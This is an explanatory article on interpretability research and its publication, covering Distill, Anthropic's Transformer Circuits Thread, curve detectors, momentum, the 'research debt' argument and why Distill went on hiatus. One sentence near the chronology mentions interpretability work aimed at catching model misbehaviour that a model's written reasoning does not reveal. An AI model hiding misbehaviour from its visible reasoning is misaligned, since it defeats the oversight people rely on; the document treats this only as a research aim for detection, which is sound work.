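# Researchers who explain their own work: Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread and AI alignment

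## Interpretability research and articles that explain it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally. Their work is part of AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of them have the unusual habit of writing long, illustrated web articles about their own results, with figures the reader can manipulate. They did so first in Distill, an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, and later on their own websites. One is the Transformer Circuits Thread (the Thread), where the interpretability team of the AI company Anthropic has published since December 2021.

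### Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total. In many networks it passes on zero if the total is negative, and researchers say it "fires" if the total is positive. A training program sets the weights by measuring how wrong the network's answers are on a large set of examples, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Because no person chose the weights, engineers can read every number in the finished network and still not know why those numbers give the right answer. Researchers in "mechanistic" interpretability look for the actual steps of the calculation, down to individual neurons and weights.

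Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, which articles in Distill described as few enough for a group to examine one by one. According to *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), neuron 379 in layer 3b fires when a curve of a particular orientation appears in its patch of the image. Ten neurons in the layer detect curves, each at a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle with a few gaps. The network developed these neurons although it was trained only to name what was in photographs.

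The evidence is good, but clearer for strong responses than for weak ones. The team drew artificial curves, and the best of these pushed the response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to each. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Strong responses went with curves, but many of the images that produced weak responses had no curve that Cammarata could see. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a further visualization did reveal faint curves that the hand-sorting had missed.

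A curve detector is an example of a feature, a pattern of activity in a network that stands for a recognisable concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature more exactly as a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. If n₁ and n₂ are features in neighbouring layers, written as rows of numbers, and W is the table of weights between the layers, the strength of the connection between the features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ.

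The curve detectors in layer 3b get most of their input from cruder curve detectors one layer earlier. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve. The later neuron's total input therefore rises when short arcs with the right slant appear at each point along a longer arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights and lower the total. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the whole procedure from the weights and then rebuilt it in an artificial network of their own.

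Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They suspected that the network spreads a feature over many neurons, which lets it fit in more features than it has neurons, and they named this superposition. This is why it helps to define features as directions. Curve detectors turned out to be an example of superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examines the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for features spread across several neurons. At least some neurons that had made no sense on their own turned out to contribute to features that do make sense.

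In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread the cat-and-car neuron. Cat faces and car fronts share a V-shaped contour, and the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Researchers in this field have not yet agreed on what the parts of a network are, so an article about a result often has to explain those parts too. *Zoom In*, for example, closes with a glossary of thirteen entries.

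### From the paper to the interactive article

Researchers usually publish machine-learning results as conference papers. They write to a deadline and a page limit, and other researchers review the submissions. Many authors also post a PDF on arXiv, a preprint server that does not require peer review. A blog post in plainer language may follow on the laboratory's site or an author's own.

Each publishing route has a drawback for researchers who want to explain their work. Distill complained that papers rushed out for conference deadlines lose clarity, and counted this as a source of "research debt", the build-up of ideas that a field has not digested or explained well. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) pointed out that arXiv took only PDFs at the time. An article on a person's or organisation's blog can seem to belong mainly to the host, which puts off collaborators.

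An interactive article is a web page whose figures run a calculation when the reader moves a control. Unlike a printed graph, it lets readers choose which cases to see, including ones the author may not have thought to print. Some articles also link each figure to a notebook, a page of code that runs in the browser, so that readers can reproduce the figure and then change the experiment. *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reports that over 6,000 readers had opened these notebooks, which is a lot for a research paper but only about 3% of those who viewed the articles concerned.

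The editors' own favourite example was Gabriel Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*. Its subject is the nudging of weights during training. The basic method, gradient descent, takes repeated steps downhill on the error:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ)

Here w is the list of weights, f is the error, ∇f is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step-size. Momentum adds a short memory z, which carries over a share β of the previous movement:

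zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)
wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

With β at zero the two methods are the same.

The article opens with a map of a curved valley, marked with a starting point and the optimum. Two sliders control α and β, and dragging either redraws the 150 steps that the method takes from the starting point. At β = 0 the method is plain gradient descent, which moves slowly once it reaches the valley floor. A higher β carries the path further along the floor but also makes it overshoot and swing from side to side. By moving the sliders, readers can see both effects that Goh sets out to explain before they reach the first equation.

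The explanation uses a simpler landscape, a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in each direction by 1 − αλ at every step, where α is the step-size and λ is the curvature in that direction. It converges only if αλ lies between 0 and 2 in every direction. Momentum, with parameter β, raises the upper limit to 2 + 2β, so the step-size can be nearly twice as large when β is close to 1. The fastest possible convergence depends on κ, the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. At the best settings, each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent and, in the long run, by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) with momentum. For κ = 100, the error shrinks by about 2% per step with gradient descent and about 18% with momentum. Further figures let the reader adjust α and β again and watch the error in each direction separately.

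Distill also reported that drawing a diagram of this way of thinking showed Goh where it was incomplete, because momentum evened out the differences between directions in ways Goh had not expected. If so, the diagram helped its author as well as readers. But this is one case, and the people who reported it ran the journal and had helped make the article.

### Originators and specialist explainers

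An originator is a researcher who produced the result being explained, while a specialist explainer explains results that others produced. Goh's article became a model of the form, but it is mostly the work of a specialist explainer. Boris Polyak had published the momentum method in 1964, and when the article appeared Goh was an optimization researcher at the University of California, Davis, explaining known theory. Three years after the article, Goh was at OpenAI and was one of six co-authors on *Zoom In*, this time as an originator. Chris Olah wrote most of that text, drawing on research by the whole team, including Goh's.

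People outside the laboratories do a good deal of explaining too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains a 2023 article from the Thread to a general audience. It starts with what an input neuron is, and includes a disclaimer that its author might "just barely, sort of" understand the material after talking to people who know it better. Within weeks of its publication, Cammarata's 2026 essay had explanations from both researchers and an outside commentator. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, is the technical companion on Goodfire's site and includes an atlas of neurons to explore. *I Can See Everything*, the commentator's newsletter post, picked out the essay's main passages for readers who might find it long and give up on it, and argued that some of the excitement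 about it was excessive.

Plenty of articles fall in between. *Why Momentum Really Works* lists only Goh as author, but Goh thanks Shan Carter, one of Distill's editors, for completely redesigning many of the interactive figures, Olah for editing at every level, and an anonymous reviewer for catching two non-trivial errors. Carter was later an author of *Zoom In*, and its note on contributions lists Carter among the people who built the team's tools. According to Distill, editors sometimes put so much work into an article that its authors offered them co-authorship. It seems reasonable to say that researchers explain their own work whenever they write or direct the explanation, even if somebody else draws the figures. But the skill and the hours may then come from a person who had no part in the discovery, and any estimate of the effort has to include that person's work.

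### Chronology

- Up to early 2017, Olah explains deep learning on a personal blog, whose articles readers open more than two million times. In March 2017 Olah announces a move to Distill.
- In September 2016 Distill publishes its first articles. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists that first issue as Volume 1, Issue 9, to match the month.
- In March 2017 Distill formally launches as a journal, after several months of informal operation. Goh's article follows on 4 April.
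- On 10 March 2020 *Zoom In* opens the Circuits thread, a series of nine short articles on the insides of vision networks. It runs until April 2021.
- On 2 July 2021 the editors announce a one-year hiatus, with the option of extending it indefinitely. Articles already under review can still come out, and the last monthly issue dates from September 2021. The hiatus has not ended.
- In December 2021 Anthropic's team starts the Thread with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models.
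- The Thread is still active five years on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, posted a short note there in October 2026, and a statement of the team's priorities followed on 3 December.

Anthropic's interpretability team says on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it publishes interactive articles because interpretability research benefits a lot from them. This benefit may be specific to interpretability, where there are neurons to look at and weights to draw. But interpretability is moving closer to the rest of alignment. The December statement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), describes a turn away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards present-day safety work, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn a year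 before, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It is an open question whether researchers elsewhere in alignment will also explain their own work in interactive articles.

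## The case for researchers explaining their own results

Researchers who spend a month explaining one result could have spent that month looking for the next. The best-known case for explaining is Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay published the month Distill formally launched. They argue that a good explanation saves its readers more effort than it takes to write, and that explaining an idea improves it. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that the person who got a result should be the one to explain it. The case for that needs other reasons, some of them specific to interpretability.

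### Research debt and interpretive labour

Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers climbs to the top and adds to it, so the next has further to climb. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is unnecessary, though people tend to admire the mountain's height as a measure of what the field has achieved. They liken the unnecessary part to technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that speed up writing software but slow down all later work on it.

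They list four forms of research debt, which the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page for alignment researchers, quotes in full:

- Poor exposition: nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so every newcomer has to struggle with it.
- Undigested ideas: most ideas start out rough, and become far easier once somebody finds the right analogies and language for them.
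- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with the first formalism it hit on. Physicists, for example, call an object with extra electrons negative.
- Noise: countless papers compete for attention, and a reader may have to fight with each one just to extract a one-sentence summary. Olah and Carter think experts feel research debt mainly in this form.

Better writing would fix poor exposition, but to fix undigested ideas and bad notation, somebody has to change the ideas themselves. The problem may also be getting worse. Oderinwale (2025) argues in *Distilling Research at Scale* that researchers now produce knowledge faster than anyone explains it.

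Interpretive labour is the effort needed to get an idea across. The explainer and the audience share it, so the less the explainer does, the more the audience has to do. Who does the work hardly matters in a conversation between two people, but it matters a great deal with an article, because the author writes it once and every reader has to understand it separately.

Olah and Carter put this into a formula for a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work. Let a be the effort each of them spends on explaining, and b the effort it takes to understand one other person's work. The effort per person is then

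O(a + bN)

where the O means that the formula gives only the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. To count exactly, each person has N − 1 colleagues to understand and spends a + b(N − 1). The group as a whole spends aN + bN(N − 1). As N rises, the total effort of explaining grows in proportion to N, and the total effort of understanding grows roughly with its square.

Raising a therefore saves time overall if the resulting cut in b, multiplied by N − 1, is larger than the rise in a. Suppose, for example, that each researcher spends 40 hours a year explaining their own work and 10 hours understanding each colleague's, and that doubling the first figure to 80 halves the second to 5. With five colleagues, each researcher's total rises from 90 hours to 105. With eight, it stays at 120. With a hundred, it falls from 1,040 hours to 580.

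Olah and Carter expect people to specialise, and the field to fragment, rather than spend 1,040 hours a year reading colleagues' work. If the researchers in the example have 400 hours a year for explaining their own work and reading each other's, the group in which everyone can follow everyone else has at most 37 members under the old habits and 65 under the new ones. Better explanations could therefore let a field grow larger before it splits. How much larger depends on how far b falls when a rises, which Olah and Carter did not measure.

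### When the extra hours pay off

The essay uses Olah's popular blog as its example. The average post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save 30 hours in total, by the essay's estimate (just under 28 for exactly 100,000 readers). Four years later, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said the most popular post had been read several million times. That post is a tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network that other people invented. Olah reached these audiences as a specialist explainer writing about established ideas, and an article on a new result will usually have far fewer readers.

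A smaller example is a fairer test, though the numbers are again invented and the arithmetic is not Olah and Carter's. Suppose a team spends 150 extra hours, nearly four working weeks, turning an ordinary paper into a well-made interactive article. The real figure varies, and Distill's editors kept some record of theirs. If the article saves each reader 10 minutes, it needs 900 readers to save the 9,000 minutes the team spent. With only 60 readers, it must save each of them two and a half hours.

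A saving on that scale is impossible for 60 people who skim the article but quite possible for 60 who mean to build on the result, because a researcher can easily lose a day or more to one obscure step. The saving therefore depends on how many readers need to understand the result in detail, which page views don't measure.

The sum is also incomplete. Some readers of a poor explanation give up after five minutes. If a better one persuades them to stay for an hour and understand the idea, the extra 55 minutes count as a loss in the sum, even though this is what the author hoped for. Some of those readers may go on to join the field. In the interview, Olah made the related point that an explanation's value can jump when it becomes better than all the alternatives, because it gains readers as well as helping each one more.

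The argument also omits points that count against the practice. An hour of the originator's time may be worth more to the field than an hour of a typical reader's. If an outsider would have written a decent explanation anyway, the originator's version adds only its improvement over that one. The author also does all the work of explaining, while readers get most of the benefit. Olah and Carter think researchers usually don't explain their work because it isn't worthwhile for most of them to divert energy from getting results, though they also consider the possibility that researchers like their work to look difficult.

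### How explaining can change an idea

The essay's second claim, that explaining improves the research, would weaken that excuse, because part of the 150 hours would then count as research time. Olah and Carter say that good explanations often involve transforming the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did. They add that researchers who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could.

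The article that opened the Thread is a good example. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wanted to work out what small transformers compute. A transformer handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Its attention heads move information from one token to another. Programmers usually describe a head in three steps. It multiplies each token's numbers by a table of weights Wᵥ, mixes the results across tokens, and multiplies the mixture by a second table Wₒ. Elhage and colleagues merged the steps:

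output at token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (WₒWᵥ) xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The formula gives the same result as before, but it now has two parts that researchers can study separately. A determines which tokens the information comes from, and the product WₒWᵥ determines what gets copied. The usual description hides this separation because programmers chose it for speed. Computing the new version as written would be very inefficient.

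The search for a clearer description was part of the research, because the new form led to results. By multiplying out the equation for a model with a single layer of attention, the team could write the model as a sum of separate paths from input to output. They found that such a model works largely from patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier word A makes C more likely to follow B, and they read tables of these patterns directly off the weights. The findings about small models were their own, but they were expert outsiders to the transformer, which none of them had invented, and they did not claim that each of their conceptual points was new.

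Recent writing about AI-assisted research gives the claim some further support. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on information theory, considers what happens when people rewrite a machine-produced derivation for human readers. In rebuilding the argument, they can discover missing quantifiers, hidden assumptions, or a program that does not match the theorem it is supposed to establish. Although they did not produce the derivation, they find these faults because they are trying to make sense of it.

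*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) puts more weight on who does the writing. It argues that authors work out and consolidate their ideas by documenting them, so researchers should form their own interpretation of a result before asking an AI system for one. It cites evidence that students learn more when they write about what they are studying. This supports the argument only by analogy, since students are learning things that somebody already knows. The paper's case and Goh's diagram of momentum provide examples and testimony rather than a measured effect, and nobody counts the explanations that taught their authors nothing.

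### Whether the explainer has to be the originator

Olah and Carter want experts to explain research, but not necessarily the experts who produced it. They write that distillation "doesn't have to be you, but it does have to be us". They rule out handing the job to people who lack a deep understanding of the subject, and they doubt that one textbook author could polish every idea in a field from scratch. They also want the research distiller to be a recognised role alongside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer, with a career path and reliable employment, so some experts would spend their careers explaining other people's results.

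Lucy Keer, who had left physics after a thesis, welcomed this part of the essay in *Research debt, double distilled*, a 2017 post on the blog Drossbucket. Keer thinks distillers differ in temperament from researchers who race to be first. Distillers keep going over the same ground because they want to understand it, and they tend to drop out of a system that rewards only new results. Keer added in the comments that an idea begins to seem obvious once Keer has grasped it, and writing it up becomes a chore. This counts against relying on originators to explain their results, because the best time to explain an idea may be just after learning it, and originators are long past that point when a result is ready to publish.

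Olah described a similar problem in the 2021 interview. People who know a subject extremely well often put great effort into an explanation that others can't follow, then make it worse when they revise it in response to complaints. Olah's hypothesis is that experts forget two advantages they have over their readers. They know the terms and ideas by heart, so they don't have to hold them in working memory, and they already know why the hard parts are worth the trouble. When they revise, they add detail, which gives readers even more to keep in mind. Experiments on expert explainers are a better guide than Olah's hypothesis to how common the problem is.

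Olah's remedies all reduce how much the reader has to remember. A diagram shows how the parts relate, so the reader doesn't have to keep this in mind. Notes on an equation or in the margin repeat what a symbol means. The author can also drop unnecessary terms and arrange the material so that a passage rarely depends on something much earlier. Someone who didn't make the discovery could do all of this, but they would need a clear way of thinking about the subject. Olah had only a personal method for finding one: "I just get really annoyed with my understanding of things until it feels nice."

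*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* shows that researchers explaining their own work can fall short of their own standards. According to Nanda's *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, it was the coolest paper Nanda had worked on, but also very long, dense and at times confusing. Nanda recorded a three-hour commentary on it. In July 2025, Olah returned to the paper in the team's *Circuits Updates* and reworked its ideas in terms of features. Both had worked on the original, and their later explanations were useful because it had left work undone.

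Researchers still have two advantages over outside experts when explaining their own results. Olah and Carter write that people often have a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have made public, partly because journals and conferences have no place for it. An outsider has to reconstruct that version from the paper. And if explaining a result reveals a gap, a researcher who is still writing can run another experiment before anyone relies on the result.

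### Thurston's two subjects

The best evidence that originators are sometimes indispensable is one of the essay's references, Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, one of the leading topologists of the time, had made major discoveries in two areas of geometry, and the paper describes what happened to those areas.

The first was the theory of foliations. As a young researcher, Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones in papers that assumed background few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thinks the field still had interesting questions, but the papers were too hard to learn from and newcomers could see little credit left to win.

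The second subject was the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure and proved this for an important class. Most topologists did not know the geometry involved; as he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". This time he concentrated on teaching the background, and sent lecture notes every couple of months to a mailing list that reached about 1,200 people. The field flourished, and other mathematicians found their own proofs.

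The comparison favours explaining, but Thurston had also left other people room to earn credit by being slow to publish proofs. Either the better explanations or the room for credit could account for the difference. Readers of the notes on the second subject found them beautiful, but reported that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. In 1993, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that Thurston had never fully published the proof, and called the result "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" (quoted in Harriss and Stange, 2026, *Mathematical Illustration*).

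Hanna and Larvor (2020) point out in *As Thurston Says* that Thurston wrote the essay in reply to that attack. They criticize how freely other authors quote it, and argue that by its own logic it applies only to pioneering research that the community cannot yet check. Reviewers are not competent to judge such work until somebody has taught it to them. Their other example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which hardly anyone apart from his students and associates could follow.

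When only the originator of a result has the ideas it depends on, no one else can explain it. Once a few more people have learned those ideas, they can take over the explaining, as they did in Thurston's second subject. A new line of work therefore needs its originators as explainers much more than a mature field does.

### Why interpretability suits the form

Olah and Jermyn (2024) point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note on the Thread, that interpretability is not a mature field. Its basic abstractions are still unsettled, which puts much of its work in Thurston's situation.

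The objects that interpretability researchers study are also unusually easy to draw. Thurston observed that mathematicians have fewer and poorer figures in their papers than in their heads, because people are bad at turning spatial understanding back into a picture. Interpretability researchers can often leave that step to a computer. For example, the weights between two curve detectors are already a small grid of numbers, which a program can colour in. Anthropic's example of how much the field gains from interactive articles is *Activation Atlases*, a Distill article in which readers can explore a map of what an image classifier represents.

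Another reason is that summary statistics, single numbers that stand in for a large body of data, can mislead. Olah and Jermyn warn against relying on them and give the example of Anscombe's quartet, four scatter plots that look completely different but have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. Researchers in an established field know what their standard measures leave out, but in interpretability they may define a new measure, calculate it carefully, and never find out whether it tracks the property they wanted. Anthropic's own team was misled this way when it tried a variation on its method for extracting features. The statistics looked promising, and the problem became clear only when people inspected the features.

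A claim about a feature often rests on many individual examples. A printed page has room for a handful, while an interactive figure can show readers hundreds and let them look for exceptions, such as neuron 379's weak responses to images with no obvious curve.

Researchers need such displays for their own work too. Olah and Jermyn say that it is almost impossible to handle data on this scale without custom interfaces, unless one reduces it to summary statistics, and they compare the interfaces to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves. If a team has already built a display to make its discovery, the only extra work for the article is making that display usable by other people. If that takes 40 hours instead of 150, and the article saves each reader 10 minutes, it needs 240 readers instead of 900 to make up for the time spent. An outside explainer would have to get hold of the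 model and the data, and perhaps build the display again. This is the most practical reason to prefer that researchers explain their own work, but it applies only where the research itself needs something that readers can use.

Pictures can also mislead. Harriss and Stange favour them, but report the traditional objection that a figure directs the reader's attention and can hide its own distortions. They also describe how a publisher cleaned up one of Benoit Mandelbrot's early images of the Mandelbrot set, removing small specks that were part of the mathematics. Mandelbrot later drew the specks back onto reprints by hand.

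Olah and Jermyn concede that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative evidence. Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise that could not have come from the measuring method or anything else besides the object being studied. In their view, the weights between curve detectors pass this test, and so did the cells that Robert Hooke saw through a microscope. Some saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of a picture that a network relied on, look richly structured but fail the test because most of their structure comes from the original picture.

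Even a pattern that passes scrutiny can be open to interpretation. Olah and Jermyn say that there is clearly something in the curve-detector weights, but that people could argue over how to interpret it.

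## Why Distill stopped publishing

Volunteers ran Distill, a peer-reviewed journal for well-explained machine-learning research that put the argument of *Research Debt* into practice. In July 2021 they announced that a journal was probably the wrong way to get more of this research. Most of the evidence comes from the editors, mainly from a progress report in August 2018 and the 2021 hiatus notice. Readers can check some of the editors' claims against the list of what Distill published and an unfriendly article by an outsider.

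### A journal as a source of credit

In *Distill*, the post that announced the journal, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none devoted to explanations and interactive articles. Traditional venues could not publish interactive figures. Explanations and interactive articles often didn't count as "real academic contributions", so their authors didn't get the support that academics get for papers. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes how authors often wrapped such work in a conventional "proxy paper" to get credit for it, which multiplied the effort.

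The founders planned a journal, a set of prizes and tools for building articles. The journal could work as they hoped only if lack of credit was what stopped researchers from producing such articles, and if a journal's approval impressed the people who award credit, such as hiring committees.

Distill therefore took care to look like a journal. It had an ISSN, the serial number libraries use for periodicals, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar. Like most journals, it had a rule against publishing the same work twice. An article had to differ substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, so a tidied-up conference paper did not qualify. The rule was partly meant to keep people from mistaking a Distill article for the blog post that accompanies a paper.

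Authors built their article as a web page and kept it on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. An editor decided within about one to four weeks whether it suited the journal, and outside reviewers then took another one to three months. They judged whether the article advanced the field's discussion, whether the author was honest about the results and their weaknesses, and whether the article communicated outstandingly well. Distill could therefore reject an article for its writing or diagrams alone, and the editors warned that they had to turn down good work that other journals might accept. When Distill published an article, it also made the reviews public. Readers could still report problems after that, and Distill might show a serious one in the margin if the author didn't address it.

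In the early years, Distill's editors helped authors design diagrams and improve their writing, because they knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article. This help produced some of the articles the editors were proudest of, but it also caused much of the journal's later trouble.

### What Distill published

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and drawn more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. Its papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals. The editors admitted that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work.

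ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, has the full record of Distill's articles. Its yearly lists, from *Distill 2016* through 2021, contain 43 articles. Olah or Carter, who launched and edited the journal, wrote or co-wrote 22 of them.

That total depends on how one counts two threads, Circuits and one about self-organizing systems. Distill's contents page lists each thread as a single entry, which lowers the total to 30 articles, 13 of them with Olah or Carter as an author.

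| Year | All articles | By Olah or Carter | Each thread counted once | By Olah or Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 22 | 30 | 13 |

"By" here includes co-authorship. The table leaves out other editors, so it may understate the editors' share of the articles. Sam Greydanus, for example, helped draft the hiatus notice and was an author of two more of the 43 articles, though perhaps before becoming an editor.

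Olah or Carter contributed to eight of the 12 articles published through 2018, but only five of the 18 published later, counting each thread as one article. Distill was attracting more outside authors in the same years that its editors were burning out. The two may be connected, since an article by newcomers to the form probably took more of an editor's time than one by Olah or Carter.

### The hours, and the attempt to reduce them

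By June 2018 Distill was telling authors that an outstanding article often took 100 hours or more to write and illustrate. Two months later the editors wrote that mentoring authors on one article could take them 20 to 80 hours. In the 2021 notice they wrote that they had often spent 50 hours or more on an early article, about as long as it would take them to write a short one themselves. They did not explain how they arrived at any of these figures, and the two estimates of editors' time probably cover many of the same articles.

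An author's 100 hours and an editor's 50 add up to 150 hours for one article. The author would have spent some of those 100 hours on an ordinary paper anyway, but an editor at an ordinary journal would not have spent 50 hours on the author's diagrams.

Even so, the published articles can't account for all the strain on the editors. Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018. If each took 20 to 80 hours of mentoring, the total was 240 to 960 hours over two years. The upper figure is about a quarter of one full-time job, shared among several people, yet the editors described themselves as severely over capacity. They presumably spent a good deal of time on submissions they never published, but they did not say how many there were.

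The prize also took more work than the editors expected. Distill received 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long, and by August 2018 it had not awarded a prize. The editors blamed their perfectionism and the lack of a good process for judging lectures, and they hoped to choose a winner by Thanksgiving.

The 2018 update contains an early version of the diagnosis the editors gave three years later. Mentoring had put some editors in "paralyzing dual roles", helping authors with an article while also deciding whether to accept it, and some authors had faced slow, indecisive reviews. Distill therefore dropped its mentoring policy and decided to consider only complete articles, judging them as they stood. The editors also planned to recruit more editors, publish more short articles, and replace individual tutoring with help that could reach many authors at once.

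Distill's output rose from three articles in 2018 to eight in 2019. But in 2021 it still described feedback and mentorship as its largest function behind the scenes. The editors had reduced the hours they spent, but every article still needed significant work. The new policy hadn't changed the standard for communication, which may be why it didn't reduce the editors' work further. When a sound article had muddled diagrams, an editor who cared about explanation still had to reject the article or help fix it.

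By then several volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals, standards they could not meet, and their failure to decide how much they owed the people who submitted articles. The founders had wanted to give authors fast reviews with editors closely involved, but the exhausted team was now offering slower reviews that were more like a typical journal's.

### What the editors concluded about credit and skill

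In the hiatus notice, Distill's editors rejected both assumptions behind the journal. They no longer believed that publication in Distill changed how seriously most institutions took unusual work. They thought more liberal institutions respected a good article wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by its publication in Distill.

The editors cite no survey or hiring decision to support this impression. They were well placed to hear how their authors' careers were going, but several of them worked at company laboratories such as Google Brain and OpenAI, which were probably among the more open-minded employers. People applying to traditional university departments had more to gain from a journal's approval, and the notice includes no testimony from them. But the editors had devoted years of unpaid work to the theory they were giving up, so they had little reason to exaggerate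 its failure.

The editors also no longer believed that researchers lacked a place to publish. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. The 59 prize entries are slight evidence against this view, because they show that plenty of people were willing to make explanations of some kind. But Distill published only 12 papers in its first two years, which fits the editors' view if few people could reach its standard without help.

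Distill's editors objected to combining mentoring with a journal partly for practical reasons. Mentoring helps most early in a project, with a few people who share the mentor's interests, but a journal's editors have to work with whoever submits, usually after the foundations of the article are in place. Many of those authors did not realize how much work remained.

Editors and authors also found it hard when an editor championed an author for weeks and then rejected the article. Some authors offered co-authorship to editors, which would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but an editor who accepted could no longer decide impartially whether to publish. Handing the decision to a colleague resolved the formal conflict of interest, but it added to the number of articles with editors as authors, which critics already complained about.

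### Editors as authors

The most detailed version of that complaint came from Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who founded The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. In June 2018, when Distill had published ten articles, he wrote there that 21 of its 26 authors worked at Google and that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. He found it tempting to dismiss Distill as "a corporate vanity journal".

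The 12 editors are three people. Anderson got 12 by adding six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after that article appeared. According to ML Anthology's lists, the ten articles have 28 author credits, shared among 15 people. Three editors out of 15 authors sounds much less alarming than 12 out of 26. The figure for Google also falls, to ten of the 15, if the five authors Anderson counted from outside the company were five different people.

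Counting articles, however, makes Distill look worse. As of mid-2018, seven of the ten articles had Olah or Carter, both editors of the journal, as an author, a higher proportion than Anderson's 12 out of 26.

Anderson also doubted that Distill was the "independent organization" that Carter and Olah had announced. Google owned its web address, and Anderson could find no sign that its official publisher, the "Distill Working Group", existed as a legal entity. Emails to the editors and to a member of the advisory board went unanswered. Anderson thought the arrangement was vague because Google wanted to avoid the legal liabilities of a publisher, but gave no direct evidence for this. Anderson was wrong to suggest that the journal was losing momentum, since it published more in 2019 than in any earlier year.

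The blogger Stephen Downes replied that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Anderson had recommended that Distill add an editorial board and a layer of management if it wanted to be taken seriously, and Downes answered that people already took it seriously. Its readers may have, but Distill's original theory depended on whether institutions did.

The editors never answered Anderson by name in either of their accounts. In August 2018 they wrote that conflicts of interest were typical of a young field and would ease as the team grew. Until then, an "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors would handle any article by an editor. Steering committee members had previously helped to find such people. Under the new policy the editors chose them, which meant less work for the committee but gave sceptics slightly more reason to object.

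By 2021 the editors had a bolder answer to criticism that Distill published their own articles. They argued that few people enjoyed making articles like Distill's and that most of those who did were likely to become editors, so the journal was bound to publish many articles by its editors. They thought these articles were a good thing about Distill, and suspected that satisfied readers who said nothing outnumbered the critics. Yet they had held back several that they believed readers would value, because of how publishing them would look. They reasoned that if publishing useful work in a journal made it look corrupt, using a journal might be the problem.

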